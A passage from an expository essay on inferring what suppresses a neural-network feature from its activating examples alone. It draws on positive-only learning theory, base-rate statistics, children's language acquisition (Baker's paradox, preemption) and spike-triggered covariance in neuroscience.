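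Shvaytser (1990), in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples*, proved a similar result that covers a single threshold unit with yes-or-no inputs, such as cues. The number of positive examples needed grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs. The elimination rule avoids this difficulty by assuming that each suppressor can silence the feature alone, but a threshold unit can also combine weak suppressors. For example, a unit might compute 3d − p − q − 1, where d and p again stand for a dose request and a prescription, and q is 1 when the text names a pharmacy. A plain dose request gives 2. Adding a prescription or a pharmacy lowers this to 1, and adding both lowers it to 0, which silences the feature. Since each of these two cues appears in some activating examples, the rule eliminates both as suppressors and wrongly predicts activation on requests that contain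 both.

Suppression can depend on many more cues than this. With 20 cues, a unit that computes 19.5 minus the number of cues present is inactive only when all 20 are present, which is one of 1,048,576 combinations. For every other combination, there is also a threshold unit that is inactive on that combination alone. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, in which the learner sees activating examples, may ask whether any input is active, and must never classify an inactive input as active. The paper shows that no learner in this model can learn all these units with a number of examples and queries that grows only polynomially with the number of cues.

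Queries do help when the inputs are points in ordinary space. In the plane, Hanneke and colleagues' learner draws the convex hull of its activating examples. At each corner of the hull, it extends the two edges that meet there and adds a third line to form a triangle around all the examples. At least one of these triangles lies inside the true half-plane. The learner finds it by querying all three corners of each triangle, because if all three are active, every point in the triangle is too.

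The method fails on combinations of cues because the learner would have to query points where a cue is only partly present, and a text either mentions a prescription or doesn't. Someone who can feed arbitrary vectors into a feature could query such points, but could usually read the feature's weights as well.

### Good predictions from a wrong list

Suppose a list contains 10,000 cues and only the prescription suppresses the drug-dose feature. Each of the other 9,999 cues appears, independently, in one dose request in a million. After 1,000 random activating examples, about ten of these harmless cues have typically appeared, so the elimination rule has removed them and still lists about 9,990 suppressors, only one of them real. But the next activating example has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing a listed cue, so the rule predicts about 99 per cent of activating inputs correctly.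 It also makes no mistakes on inactive inputs. The rule's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that any particular cue on the list suppresses the feature.

Requiring a learner to give a shorter description can increase its errors. Suppose the investigator knows that exactly one of two cues, a pharmacy or a child patient, suppresses the feature, but the activating examples contain neither. The closure learner avoids choosing between them by predicting activation only on requests without either cue. A learner that must name one suppressor has to guess. If it chooses the child when the pharmacy is the real suppressor, it wrongly predicts activation on requests that name a pharmacy, which could make up half of all text.

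Ben-David and colleagues worked out when a learner can succeed if its output must belong to the class. The class must have finite VC dimension and what they call uniform exterior separability. A class has this property if, for any small share η, there is a fixed list length such that every sample has a list of that length, made up of candidates that fit the sample, in which no input outside the sample's closure belongs to more than a share η of the candidates. The learner picks a candidate from the list at random, so the probability that it wrongly includes any given inactive input is at most η. The class with the pharmacy and the child lacks this property because, in any list drawn from its two candidates, at least half the entries include requests with one of the cues.

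In one of their examples, the class contains {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} where i is 3 or more. Suppose the sample contains many 1s and many 2s but nothing else. The target must then have a third member, so the learner outputs {1, 2, i} with i chosen at random from a long range. This i is almost certainly wrong, but the learner's predictions are accurate because i is unlikely to be a common input. The example refuted a conjecture that Balas Natarajan made in 1987.

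*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a class for which the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove that a learner making no random choices can learn it from positive examples alone. This happens only with extremely large infinite sets of inputs. For inputs that can be numbered, as texts can, the paper gives a complete criterion for learnability.

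### When a missing cue is surprising

The elimination rule does not distinguish the prescription from thousands of harmless cues, but they differ in how often one would expect to see them. A cue's base rate p is how often it occurs among inputs that would activate the feature if the cue had no effect. If the cue is harmless, the probability that n random activating examples all lack it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

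If a cue has a base rate of 1 per cent, the probability that 20 examples all lack it by chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so its absence would be unsurprising. It takes 299 examples to bring the probability below 5 per cent.

| Base rate of a harmless cue | Chance that 20 examples lack it | Chance that 40 examples lack it | Examples needed for one cue | Examples needed for 10,000 cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
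| 10% | 12% | 1.5% | 29 | 116 |
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 299 | 1,215 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 96% | 2,995 | 12,200 |

The last column corrects for the number of cues. If someone checks 10,000 harmless cues, each with a base rate of 1 per cent, against 299 examples, about 500 will be missing by chance. The usual correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of cues, so each absence must have a probability below 0.0005 per cent. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, but raises the number of examples needed from 299 to about 1,215.

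With 20 examples, an investigator who had one particular cue in mind beforehand can flag it as missing only if its base rate is at least about 14 per cent. For a search through 10,000 cues, the base rate has to be at least about 46 per cent. With 40 examples, the number that Paulo and colleagues gave their describing model, these thresholds fall to about 7 and 26 per cent. If a tenth of dose requests mention a prescription, 40 random examples can therefore support an existing suspicion about prescriptions, but they can't identify prescriptions from among 10,000 candidates.

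Bayes' rule leads to a similar conclusion. A cue that always silences the feature is certain to be missing from the activating examples, while a harmless cue with base rate p is missing from all n examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The absence multiplies the odds that the cue is a suppressor by 1/(1 − p)ⁿ. For a base rate of 10 per cent and 40 examples, the factor is about 68. Prior odds of 1 to 10,000 become about 1 to 150, so the cue is still probably harmless. For a base rate of 1 per cent and 1,215 examples, the factor is about 200,000, and the same prior odds become about 20 to 1 in favour of suppression. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* uses a Bayesian analysis of this kind to predict that people will notice an absence more readily when it is less probable.

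### The size principle

The same factor follows from the size principle in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001). If an example is drawn at random from a target set of |h| members, each member has probability 1/|h| of being drawn. When a smaller and a larger set both fit the examples, each new example therefore makes the smaller set more probable relative to the larger one.

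*The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* describes someone picking two animals at random from a list of all those that produce a certain substance, and getting a wolf and a dog. If the list contains only the 36 species of canine, the probability of this is 1/36 × 1/35. If it contains 5,000 mammals, the probability is 1/5,000 × 1/4,999. The two examples are nearly 20,000 times as likely if the list contains only canines. In a similar example from *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity*, someone hears the new word "fep" applied to three Dalmatians. If the word meant any dog, it would be a "suspicious coincidence" that no other breed had turned up.

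For the drug-dose feature, a share 1 − p of dose requests mention no prescription. If every dose request is equally common, each activating example is 1/(1 − p) times as likely under "dose requests that mention no prescription" as under "dose requests". Over n examples, these factors multiply to 1/(1 − p)ⁿ, as before. In real text, some inputs are more common than others, so a set's size should mean its share of the text rather than its number of members.

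The gain depends on how the investigator chose the examples. In strong sampling, the investigator draws them at random from the target set. In weak sampling, the investigator chooses inputs without regard to the target and then checks whether they belong to it. Suppose the investigator writes 40 dose requests, never thinks to mention a prescription, and all 40 activate the feature. Prescriptions are missing only because of what the investigator chose to write. Both descriptions predict the activations with certainty, so the examples don't favor the narrower one. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* draws the same distinction for grammar, where a sentence's absence is evidence against it only if the learner assumes that the observed sentences were drawn from the language.

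The usual search for activating examples satisfies strong sampling if researchers run random text through the network and choose at random from the passages that activate the feature. But passages from the same document may share a topic and style, so 40 of them can amount to far fewer than 40 independent examples.

### Finding the base rate in unlabelled text

Someone with a list of activating examples but no access to the network can still estimate base rates from ordinary text. Theorists call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) analyses a simple method for it. Among the candidates that contain every positive example, the learner picks the one that covers the fewest unlabelled inputs. This works for every class of candidates with finite VC dimension, provided that the class includes the target and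 the positives are a random sample of the target. Up to logarithmic factors, the method needs about d/ε positive examples and as many unlabelled ones, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the allowed error.

Half-spaces are therefore learnable in this setting, and so is the class containing "A" and "A except b". If the exception b makes up half of all text, b appears often in an unlabelled sample but never in the activating examples.

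Suppose a million unlabelled passages include 5,000 dose requests, of which 500 mention a prescription. If none of the activating examples mentions a prescription, the learner selects "dose requests that mention no prescription" because it covers 4,500 passages instead of 5,000. It would make the same choice after three activating examples, and it would also exclude passages containing any harmless cue absent from those examples. The guarantee is only that wrongly excluded inputs become rare as the examples accumulate. Like the elimination rule, the method can predict activations well without identifying the suppressor.

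On these numbers, the base rate of prescriptions is 10 per cent, so 40 random examples would all lack a harmless mention of one only 1.5 per cent of the time. This result depends heavily on the comparison group. If 1,000 of the million passages mention a prescription, the rate in text as a whole is 0.1 per cent. Someone who used that rate would calculate a 96 per cent chance that all 40 lack a mention, and would see nothing unusual.

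A harmless cue can also look like a suppressor because it tends to accompany a real one. Suppose 10 per cent of dose requests mention a prescription, 10 per cent name a pharmacy, and 9 per cent do both. Only prescriptions suppress the feature. The activating examples therefore come from the 90 per cent of requests that don't mention a prescription, and one in 90 of those names a pharmacy. A random sample of 40 activating examples has about a 64 per cent chance of including no pharmacies, but an investigator who assumes a base rate of 10 per cent will calculate the chance as 1.5 per cent and conclude that pharmacies probably suppress the feature. The correct base rate is one in 90, but the investigator can't calculate it without already knowing that prescriptions suppress the feature.

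The guarantee for unlabelled data also assumes that some description in the class is exactly right, which is unlikely for a real feature. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that without this assumption, a learner that doesn't know whether the feature is active on 1 per cent or 99 per cent of inputs can have 99 times the error of the best description in the class. Researchers with access to the network can directly measure how often the feature is active. A learner that knows this can get close to the best description in any class of finite VC dimension, though the number of examples it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

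The unlabelled text also need not exactly match the distribution of the network's inputs. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) prove that every class of finite VC dimension remains learnable with text from a different source, as long as anything common in the real inputs is not too rare in that source. For example, if the source is an even mixture of the real inputs and something else, no kind of input is more than twice as common in the real inputs as in the mixture. In the simplest version of their bound, the number of examples grows with the square of this maximum factor, so a factor of two means about four times as many examples. The factor could be much larger between a hospital's questions and general web text, especially for the drug questions that matter most.

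### Strongest examples are not random examples

All these calculations fail if the examples are the ones with the highest activations. Suppose a tenth of all activating inputs mention a child. Mentioning a child has no effect on the feature, but people word these requests in a way that activates it less strongly, so only 1 per cent of the strongest examples mention one. There is then about a 67 per cent chance that none of the 40 strongest examples mentions a child. Someone who treats them as a random sample of activating inputs will put that chance at 1.5 per cent and suspect that mentioning a child suppresses the feature.

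Mansouri and Ben-David measure this kind of bias with a number r. For each group of inputs that matters to the learner, they divide the group's share of the examples by its share of all positives, and r is a lower bound on these ratios. The number of positive examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/r. If children appear at a tenth of their proper share, r is at most 0.1, so the learner may need ten times as many examples. If a group never reaches the top of the list, r is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. In the extreme case, where every positive example is the same input, Mansouri and Ben-David call the task unsolvable.

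Sampling equally from each quartile of the positive activations largely avoids this bias, because each quartile contains a quarter of the activating inputs. If a description was written from the top-activating examples, the missing-cue calculation should use a separate random sample.

### Partial suppression in graded activations

If mentioning a prescription only weakens the activation, some activating examples will still mention one. If 20 of 200 randomly sampled activating examples do, the investigator can compare their average activation with that of the other 180. The elimination rule would miss any difference because it rules out prescriptions as a suppressor the first time one appears in an activating example. The comparison can still mislead if requests that mention prescriptions differ in other ways, such as in length.

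The comparison can also understate the effect, because inputs suppressed to zero drop out of the sample. Suppose half of dose requests would give an activation of 3 and half an activation of 1, and a prescription subtracts 2 from either. With a prescription, the strong requests fall to 1 and the weak ones to −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. The activating examples then average 2 without a prescription and 1 with a prescription, so the prescription seems to subtract 1 instead of 2.

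A cue that suppresses the feature appears less often in activating examples than in all inputs. Suppose 10 per cent of dose requests mention a prescription, and the feature activates on half of those and on all the other requests. Prescriptions then appear in 5 of every 95 activating examples, or about 5.3 per cent. A cue that appears in activating examples about half as often as expected may therefore be suppressing the feature on some inputs. Detecting the shortfall takes many more than 40 examples, because a harmless cue with a base rate of 10 per cent would often appear in only two of 40 by chance.

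### Cues with a base rate of zero

An investigator with access to the network can often avoid these inferences. If the text contains dose requests that mention prescriptions, the investigator can run them through the network and see whether the feature is active. The missing-cue calculation is then mainly useful for choosing which of many candidate cues to check first.

If the cue never occurs together with the trigger, however, there are no passages with both to run through the network. Estimating the base rate by assuming that the two are independent can be misleading. Suppose one passage in 1,000 asks for a drug dose and one in 10,000 contains chess moves. If these were independent, ten billion passages should include about 1,000 with both, and finding none among the activating examples would look like overwhelming evidence that chess moves suppress the feature. But the two topics are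 not independent, and the collection may contain no such passage.

If the collection contains no chess moves, their base rate is zero, and (1 − 0)ⁿ equals 1 for every n, so they are certain to be missing from the activating examples whether or not they affect the feature. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) describes strings that a source never produces as "statistically invisible" to a learner that has only positive examples from that source.

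## How children learn what cannot be said without being corrected

Children learning a language are in a similar position to someone who reads only activating examples. They hear sentences that belong to the language, and hardly anyone tells them which sentences don't. Yet they come to reject many sentences that nobody warned them about. Linguists and psychologists have debated how since the 1970s, and each of their explanations relies on something that a list of activating examples may not include.

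### Baker's problem

English speakers can say "give a book to the library" or "give the library a book". Linguists call the second form, which puts the recipient straight after the verb, a double-object construction. "Tell" and "promise" also allow both forms, but speakers say "donate a book to the library" and reject "donate the library a book", even though they understand it.

Suppose a child has heard "give the library a book" and "donate a book to the library", and concludes that any verb of giving can go in either construction. This rule wrongly allows "donate the library a book". Adults don't say that, but they do use "donate" with "to", which the rule also allows, so nothing the child hears can contradict it. A rule that was too narrow, such as one that let only "give" take a double object, would soon be contradicted by a phrase like "promise Grandma a card".

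The linguist C. L. Baker described this problem in 1979, and MacWhinney (2004) lists "Baker's Paradox" among several names for it. The rule about verbs of giving corresponds to the description "requests for a drug dose", and "donate" corresponds to the prescription.

Baker's own solution was that children are conservative and use each verb only in the constructions they have heard it in. Ruth Watkins explains that this failed because children also use verbs in constructions they haven't heard them in. The psychologist Melissa Bowerman recorded her own children saying things like "I said her no", at three years and one month, and "Choose me the ones that I can have". According to *Baker's Paradox IV* (2014), a post on a linguistics blog, children overextend the two constructions about 5 per cent of the time. Three-year-olds who hear an invented verb in "I pilked the cup to Petey" can go on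 to say "I pilked Petey the cup". Adults aren't conservative either. Chung and Gordon (1998) point out that people say "fax me the letter", although the verb only recently entered the language. A solution therefore has to explain both why children generalise beyond what they have heard and how they later stop making these mistakes.

### Whether parents correct grammar

The paradox would disappear if parents reliably told children which sentences were wrong, but Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that they don't. According to *Feedback to first language learners* (Demetras, Post and Snow, 1986), Brown and Hanlon found that mothers were no more likely to approve of well-formed sentences than ill-formed ones, and no more likely to misunderstand the ill-formed ones. The mothers' approval depended on whether the child had said something true.

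Demetras and colleagues looked for subtler feedback in recordings of four mothers talking to their two-year-olds at home. Explicit corrections made up about 3 per cent of the mothers' immediate replies, and were at least as likely after a well-formed utterance as after an ill-formed one. Other replies did depend on the child's grammar. All four mothers most often continued the conversation after a well-formed utterance, but three of them most often asked a clarifying question after an ill-formed one.

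A clarifying question does little to help a child find the mistake. When a boy named Ben said "hat", his mother asked "She has a hat on?", and it is unclear whether she had trouble with his meaning or his grammar. Six judges could not reliably identify the type of error behind such questions, except when the child had mispronounced a word.

Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, argued that feedback this noisy is too weak to matter. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical. To see why the number is so high, suppose a parent asks a clarifying question after 35 per cent of ungrammatical sentences and 20 per cent of grammatical ones. The child would have to say the same sentence about 100 times and count the questions to keep the chance of error either way to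 5 per cent or less.

Marcus also objected that no type of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error. Some of the apparent feedback may even result from how researchers classify replies. Parents nearly always speak grammatically, so the sentences they repeat exactly from a child will usually be grammatical, even if they pay no attention to the child's grammar.

*Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (Chouinard and Clark, 2003) makes the best case that adults do correct children's errors. A reformulation expresses what the child meant in the conventional way, as when a child says "he falled" and a parent answers "yes, he fell". Because only the wording changes, the child can see both that something was wrong and what it was. Chouinard and Clark followed five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults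 reformulated the children's errors significantly more often than they repeated error-free utterances, and did so at similar rates for errors of sound, word form, vocabulary and syntax. The children noticed the reformulations, sometimes repeating the corrected words and objecting when an adult had misunderstood them.

It is less clear that reformulations make errors disappear. Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995), in *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, examined more than 9,000 uses of nouns that require an article or a similar word, by three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah. The more replies a child received such as "The sun fall down?" in answer to "Sun fall down", the less grammatical the child's later speech tended to be. If these replies worked as corrections, children who received more of them should have omitted fewer articles in the following weeks. This correlation doesn't show that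 reformulations do harm, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they eliminate errors. Morgan and colleagues also point out that parents reword correct sentences, for instance answering "He turned the light on" with "Yes, he turned on the light", so a child who treated every rewording as a correction would stop using some correct sentences.

Children can also be corrected only on sentences they say. A child who has never said "donate the library a book" has never been corrected for it, yet will probably reject it as an adult. Some correction probably does happen, but it can't fully explain how children learn what cannot be said.

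### What Gold's theorem has to do with children

Gold proved that many classes of languages can't be identified from positive examples alone, which seems to bear directly on whether children are born with limits on the languages they will consider. One argument is that they must be, because they learn their language without negative examples. Johnson rejects this argument, but also shows that many of its critics misunderstood Gold's theorem.

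Gold's theorem covers every learner, including those with biases and poor memories, though some critics objected that his learner had no biases or needed unlimited memory to test every possible grammar. Others objected that Gold's learner hears sentences in isolation, while children also observe the situation and the speaker's tone of voice. Johnson replies that the proof would still work if each example included a full description of the situation.

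Johnson himself objects that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. Gold meant exact identification in the limit, from any order of examples. Psychologists mean roughly that almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, will acquire something close enough to the language by about the age of five. Neither implies the other. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, a limit that doesn't matter for real calculators because the exceptions don't come up in ordinary use.

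This distinction allows for indirect negative evidence. Under ordinary conditions, a child who expects a sentence and never hears it can move to a narrower grammar, and Johnson accepts that this could solve problems like Baker's. Whether children do this is a question for experiments.

### Limits on what the learner will guess

One proposed solution is the subset principle, under which the learner always guesses the smallest language that fits the examples. A child who follows it never has to narrow the guess, because any sentence that doesn't fit can only make the guess larger. The elimination rule for a known list of suppressors follows the same principle.

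The subset principle works only if the set of candidate languages is restricted. If any set of sentences could be a language, the smallest one that fits would contain only the sentences heard so far, and the child would never say anything new. The principle also predicts that children will be too cautious, so it does not easily explain why they say things like "I said her no".

Steven Pinker proposed a different restriction in *Learnability and Cognition* (1989). As Chung and Gordon explain, he argued that the seemingly arbitrary restrictions on double objects follow from the verbs' meanings. English verbs fall into narrow classes, and a child learns which classes allow the construction. People say "throw me the box" but not "pull me the box", because throwing gives an object a single push and pulling moves it continuously. By his account, "fax" could take a double object immediately because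 it joined a class of verbs for sending messages by some device. Meaning alone can't exclude "donate", which means much the same as "give", so for such verbs Pinker relied on sound. Verbs that sound Latin in origin tend to resist the construction.

Experiments support a role for meaning. *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?* asked children to judge verbs beginning with "un-", some of them ungrammatical. For nine- and ten-year-olds, the meaning of the verb predicted the ratings in every analysis. The frequency of competing words also had some effect. But a child who has put a verb in the wrong class still needs evidence to discover the mistake.

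### Evidence from what people say instead

Two other proposals rely on frequency. A child might say "The clown laughed the man", meaning that the clown made him laugh. According to the entrenchment hypothesis, this sentence seems less acceptable each time the child hears an ordinary use of "laugh", such as "the man laughed" or "she laughed at him", because it becomes stranger that "laughed the man" never comes up.

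According to the statistical preemption hypothesis, only some uses of a verb help a child learn that a form is unacceptable. Someone who says "the man laughed" may have had no clown to mention, so the sentence isn't evidence about whether "the clown laughed the man" was available. "The clown made the man laugh" is evidence, because the speaker wanted to express that meaning and chose another form. Preemption therefore counts only the occasions when the missing form would have fitted. Similarly, an investigator who wonders about prescriptions should count them among dose requests, not in all text.

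Hearing an alternative to a sentence once is little evidence that the sentence is wrong. For example, English allows both "give a book to the library" and "give the library a book". The child has to notice that people use both forms with "give" but keep choosing the first with "donate". This requires understanding what the speaker meant and roughly remembering how often each form occurs.

Bayesian models assign probabilities based on such absences. In 2004, Terry Regier and Susanne Gahl modelled how children might learn what "one" refers to in sentences such as "Here's a yellow bottle. Do you see another one?" If "one" could stand for just "bottle", speakers would sometimes use it in such sentences for bottles of other colours. A child who hears it used only for yellow bottles can conclude, by the size principle, that it stands for "yellow bottle". Linguists had often explained such knowledge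 by assuming that children are born with specific grammatical rules. Pearl and Mis (2016) describe more recent work suggesting that less specific knowledge may be enough.

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010) extended the Bayesian approach to verbs. Their model learns how each verb behaves and, at the same time, how verbs behave in general. Suppose a learner has heard a new verb three times, always with "to". In one language, nine verbs in ten use both constructions equally often and one in ten takes only "to". A verb that allows both would appear with "to" all three times with probability 1/8, so the odds that the new verb is restricted are 0.1 to 0.9 × 1/8, which gives a probability of about 47 per cent. In a second language, the proportions are reversed, and the same three sentences make the probability about 99 per cent. What the learner can infer from never hearing the verb in the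 other construction therefore depends largely on what the learner knows about other verbs. Perfors and colleagues report that their model reproduces how children's learning develops over time, and they offer it as one of a class of models that can resolve Baker's paradox.

In all these accounts, a learner must expect something before its absence can count as evidence. Ramscar and colleagues (2013) illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes, who infers from a dog's silence that it knew the intruder. He can infer this only because he expected the dog to bark. Children never hear most possible sentences, and nearly all of those absences are uninformative.

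### Preemption against entrenchment

Entrenchment and preemption are hard to separate in natural language, because every use that counts for preemption also counts for entrenchment. Verbs that are common overall also tend to be common in the rival construction. In *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (2015), children aged five to six, children aged nine to ten, and young adults rated errors such as "Daddy giggled the baby". The nine- to ten-year-olds and adults disliked the errors more when the verb was more frequent overall, as entrenchment predicts. The frequency of the closest rival, "made the baby giggle", had no detectable effect.

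Later work complicated this result. In *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment*, Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018) combined four reanalyses, a replication and a meta-analysis, and found evidence for both preemption and entrenchment. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* tested speakers of English, Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew and the Mayan language K'iche'. It found that verb frequencies mattered but could not separate the two explanations, because the frequencies that each explanation depends on were correlated.

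An invented language avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses what each learner hears. *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (Samara et al., 2023) reports five such studies with adults and children. Participants learned made-up words that combined with particles, but some "restricted" words never appeared in certain combinations. One group heard the restricted words in a rival combination with a similar meaning, while another heard them only in combinations with different meanings. Everyone then rated the missing combinations, both for the restricted words and for words they had not heard in training.

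In all five studies, the preemption group rated the missing combinations as less acceptable for restricted words than for new ones. The entrenchment group showed no such difference, and three of the studies found positive evidence that there was none. This is the best evidence so far that learners need to see what occurred instead. But these experiments offer far less exposure than years of hearing English, and entrenchment may need more time to have an effect. The study of "un-" verbs found signs of both effects in nine- and ten-year-olds but not in younger children.

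### Language models trained on edited text

Researchers can remove every instance of "made her laugh" from a language model's training text, which nobody can do with the speech a child hears. They can then measure the surprisal of a sentence that was not in the training text, which is higher when the model assigns the sentence a lower probability. Surprisal is usually measured in bits, and halving a word's probability adds one bit.

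Language models learn grammatical patterns partly from sentences that contain no direct example of them. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) trained models on text without direct examples of several grammatical patterns and found that transformers, the usual type of language model, could still learn regularities of sentence structure. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) identified, for each of 15 grammatical phenomena, the 60,000 most influential training sentences that were not direct examples. When the researchers removed these sentences and retrained the models, accuracy on every phenomenon fell further than when they removed a matched random set.

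Word order elsewhere in a language can even affect the choice between "give the library a book" and "give a book to the library". English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025), researchers balanced the training sentences with these constructions so that they no longer showed this preference. A model still learned this preference if other sentences put short phrases first, and gradually lost it as more of them put long phrases first.

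However, this evidence is mostly about how models extend a pattern, while Baker's problem is how learners stop extending one. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) studied verbs that resist the passive, such as "last" (nobody says "an hour was lasted by the meeting"). They removed, altered or added relevant sentences in the training text. The verb's frequency and its meaning, specifically whether it describes something being affected, independently influenced the models' judgements. They did not separately test whether rival forms matter more than other uses.

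Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) reported strong evidence that language models know what not to say, in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* They measured how many more bits per word a model needed for an unconventional sentence than for the conventional one. For Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, the difference averaged 2.41 bits for verbs that strongly favour one construction, such as "donate", and 0.33 bits for verbs that use both about equally. It averaged 2.36 bits for 20 verbs that have one dominant rival form and 0.91 bits for 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. Further training with altered frequencies of the rival forms shifted the difference as preemption predicts.

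Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, object to using a difference of this kind. Suppose a model needs 8 bits per word for "Tommy laughed Mary" and 5 for "Tommy made Mary laugh", a difference of 3. If researchers remove sentences like the second from the training text, the second may need 7 bits while the first still needs 8. The model is no more likely to produce the error than before, but the difference has fallen to 1, which wrongly suggests that it is.

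Wang and colleagues therefore measured only the error. They trained models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, and focused on six verbs: go, laugh, cry, sleep, sneeze and smile. For each verb they made two versions of the text. One lacked every sentence with the rival form, such as "made her laugh" (99 sentences for "laugh"), and the other lacked the same number of other uses of the verb. The verb was equally frequent in both, so preemption predicts that the models trained without the rival form would assign the error a higher probability.

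In fact they gave it a lower probability, probably because other verbs allow both forms, as in "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil". A model that has learned this connection can treat "made Mary laugh" as a sign that "laughed Mary" is possible too. When Wang and colleagues removed such rival forms for all verbs at once, they found weak preemption. Samara and colleagues' participants learned from a rival that the missing form was wrong, but the same kind of evidence could lead language models to treat that form as possible. This may be because text alone gives them little information about what the speaker was trying to say.

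### From verbs to features

A model that describes features faces Baker's problem with much less evidence. It often has about 40 activating examples, whereas a child hears about 4,280,000 sentences while acquiring a language, according to one estimate that Johnson quotes. The model also lacks the short list of candidate rules that the subset principle requires, but an investigator could supply one. For example, someone who knows about absorption might first suspect individual words that have their own features, such as "short" for the feature for words starting with S. Such a list would do for features roughly what Pinker's classes do for verbs, provided that it includes the real suppressor.

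The strongest activating examples don't give reliable frequencies either. Researchers can fix this with random sampling, and the model by Perfors and colleagues suggests that they could also use results from other features in the same network. If most of a few hundred tested features had a certain type of suppressor, an investigator would have good reason to suspect one in the next feature after seeing only a few examples. The same examples would be weak evidence in a network where such suppressors were rare.

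Preemption depends on seeing what occurred instead, which a single feature's list of examples does not show. When a dose request mentions a prescription, the drug-dose feature does not activate, but another feature may, perhaps one for questions about prescribed medicines. Someone who looked at both features' examples could notice that the second list contains a kind of dose request that never appears in the first. This would only be a reason for suspicion, since two features can be active on the same passage, just as "give" allows two constructions. The results of Wang and colleagues also suggest that a learner can mistake a rival for evidence that the missing case is normal.

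A more basic reason to doubt that children's success carries over to neural networks is that exceptions survive in a language only if each generation can learn them from what it hears. If children couldn't work out from ordinary speech that "donate" sounds wrong with a double object, they would grow up saying "donate the library a book", and the exception would disappear. But training keeps a feature's suppressors if they help the network's performance, whether or not anyone could infer them from activating examples.

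The investigator has one great advantage over the child: the investigator can query the network. A child who tries "donate the library a book" may get a puzzled look, a reformulation or just the next remark in the conversation. By Marcus's estimate, the child would need dozens of attempts to be reasonably sure what the replies meant. An investigator who adds a prescription to a dose request can read the feature's activation after a single run, but the difficulty is thinking of prescriptions in the first place.

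## Recordings from biological neurons

An investigator who can't think of the right cue to test can use random stimuli instead, as neuroscientists often do with biological neurons. They show an animal thousands of random images while an electrode records a neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other cells. The images that came just before spikes are the activating examples. The experimenter also knows every image shown and set their probabilities, so the base rates are known in advance, whereas someone working with ordinary text has to estimate them.

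Suppose an investigator tested the drug-dose unit this way, using texts that each have a 1/2 chance of containing a dose request and an independent 1/2 chance of mentioning a prescription. About half of all the texts would mention a prescription, but none of the activating examples would, so the investigator could identify the suppressor just by comparing the average activating example with the average text.

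Averaging the stimuli that activate a visual neuron can miss suppression, because opposite stimuli often both suppress the neuron. If a bar suppresses it equally when brighter than the background and when darker, the two effects cancel in the average.

### Spike-triggered covariance

Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, explain how to find such suppression by looking at variance as well as the average.

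1. Write each stimulus as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every bar on a screen over the last few frames. Each list is then a point in a space with one dimension per number.
2. Collect the N stimuli s₁, …, s_N that came just before spikes, and compute their average, A.
3. Compute the covariance matrix C = Σ(sᵢ − A)(sᵢ − A)ᵀ / (N − 1). The variance of these stimuli along any direction u of length 1 is uᵀCu.
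4. Find the directions in which this variance is highest and lowest. These are eigenvectors of C, and their eigenvalues are the variances.
5. Compare each variance with that of all the stimuli along the same direction.

Unusually high variance along a direction means that extreme values along it make a spike more likely. Unusually low variance means that they make a spike less likely, so the direction is suppressive.

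Some variances will be high or low by chance. To allow for this, the experimenter shifts the whole record of spikes by a random amount of time, which breaks its connection with the stimuli, and repeats the analysis. Doing this about 1,000 times gives the range of variances expected by chance. If a variance from the unshifted record lies outside that range, the experimenter counts its direction as significant, removes that direction and tests the rest.

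### An example with two bars

Let x and y be the brightness of two bars relative to a grey background. A computer draws each independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron fires with probability

0.2 × exp(−y²/2)

The first bar has no effect. The neuron fires 20 per cent of the time when the second bar is grey (y = 0), but only 2.7 per cent of the time when y is 2 or −2.

To find how y is distributed among the stimuli that preceded spikes, we multiply its original bell curve, which is proportional to exp(−y²/2), by the firing probability. The result is proportional to exp(−y²), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/2.

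| | All stimuli | Stimuli before spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of x | 0 | 0 |
| Average of y | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of x | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of y | 1 | 0.5 |

The averages show nothing, but the low variance of y reveals the suppression.

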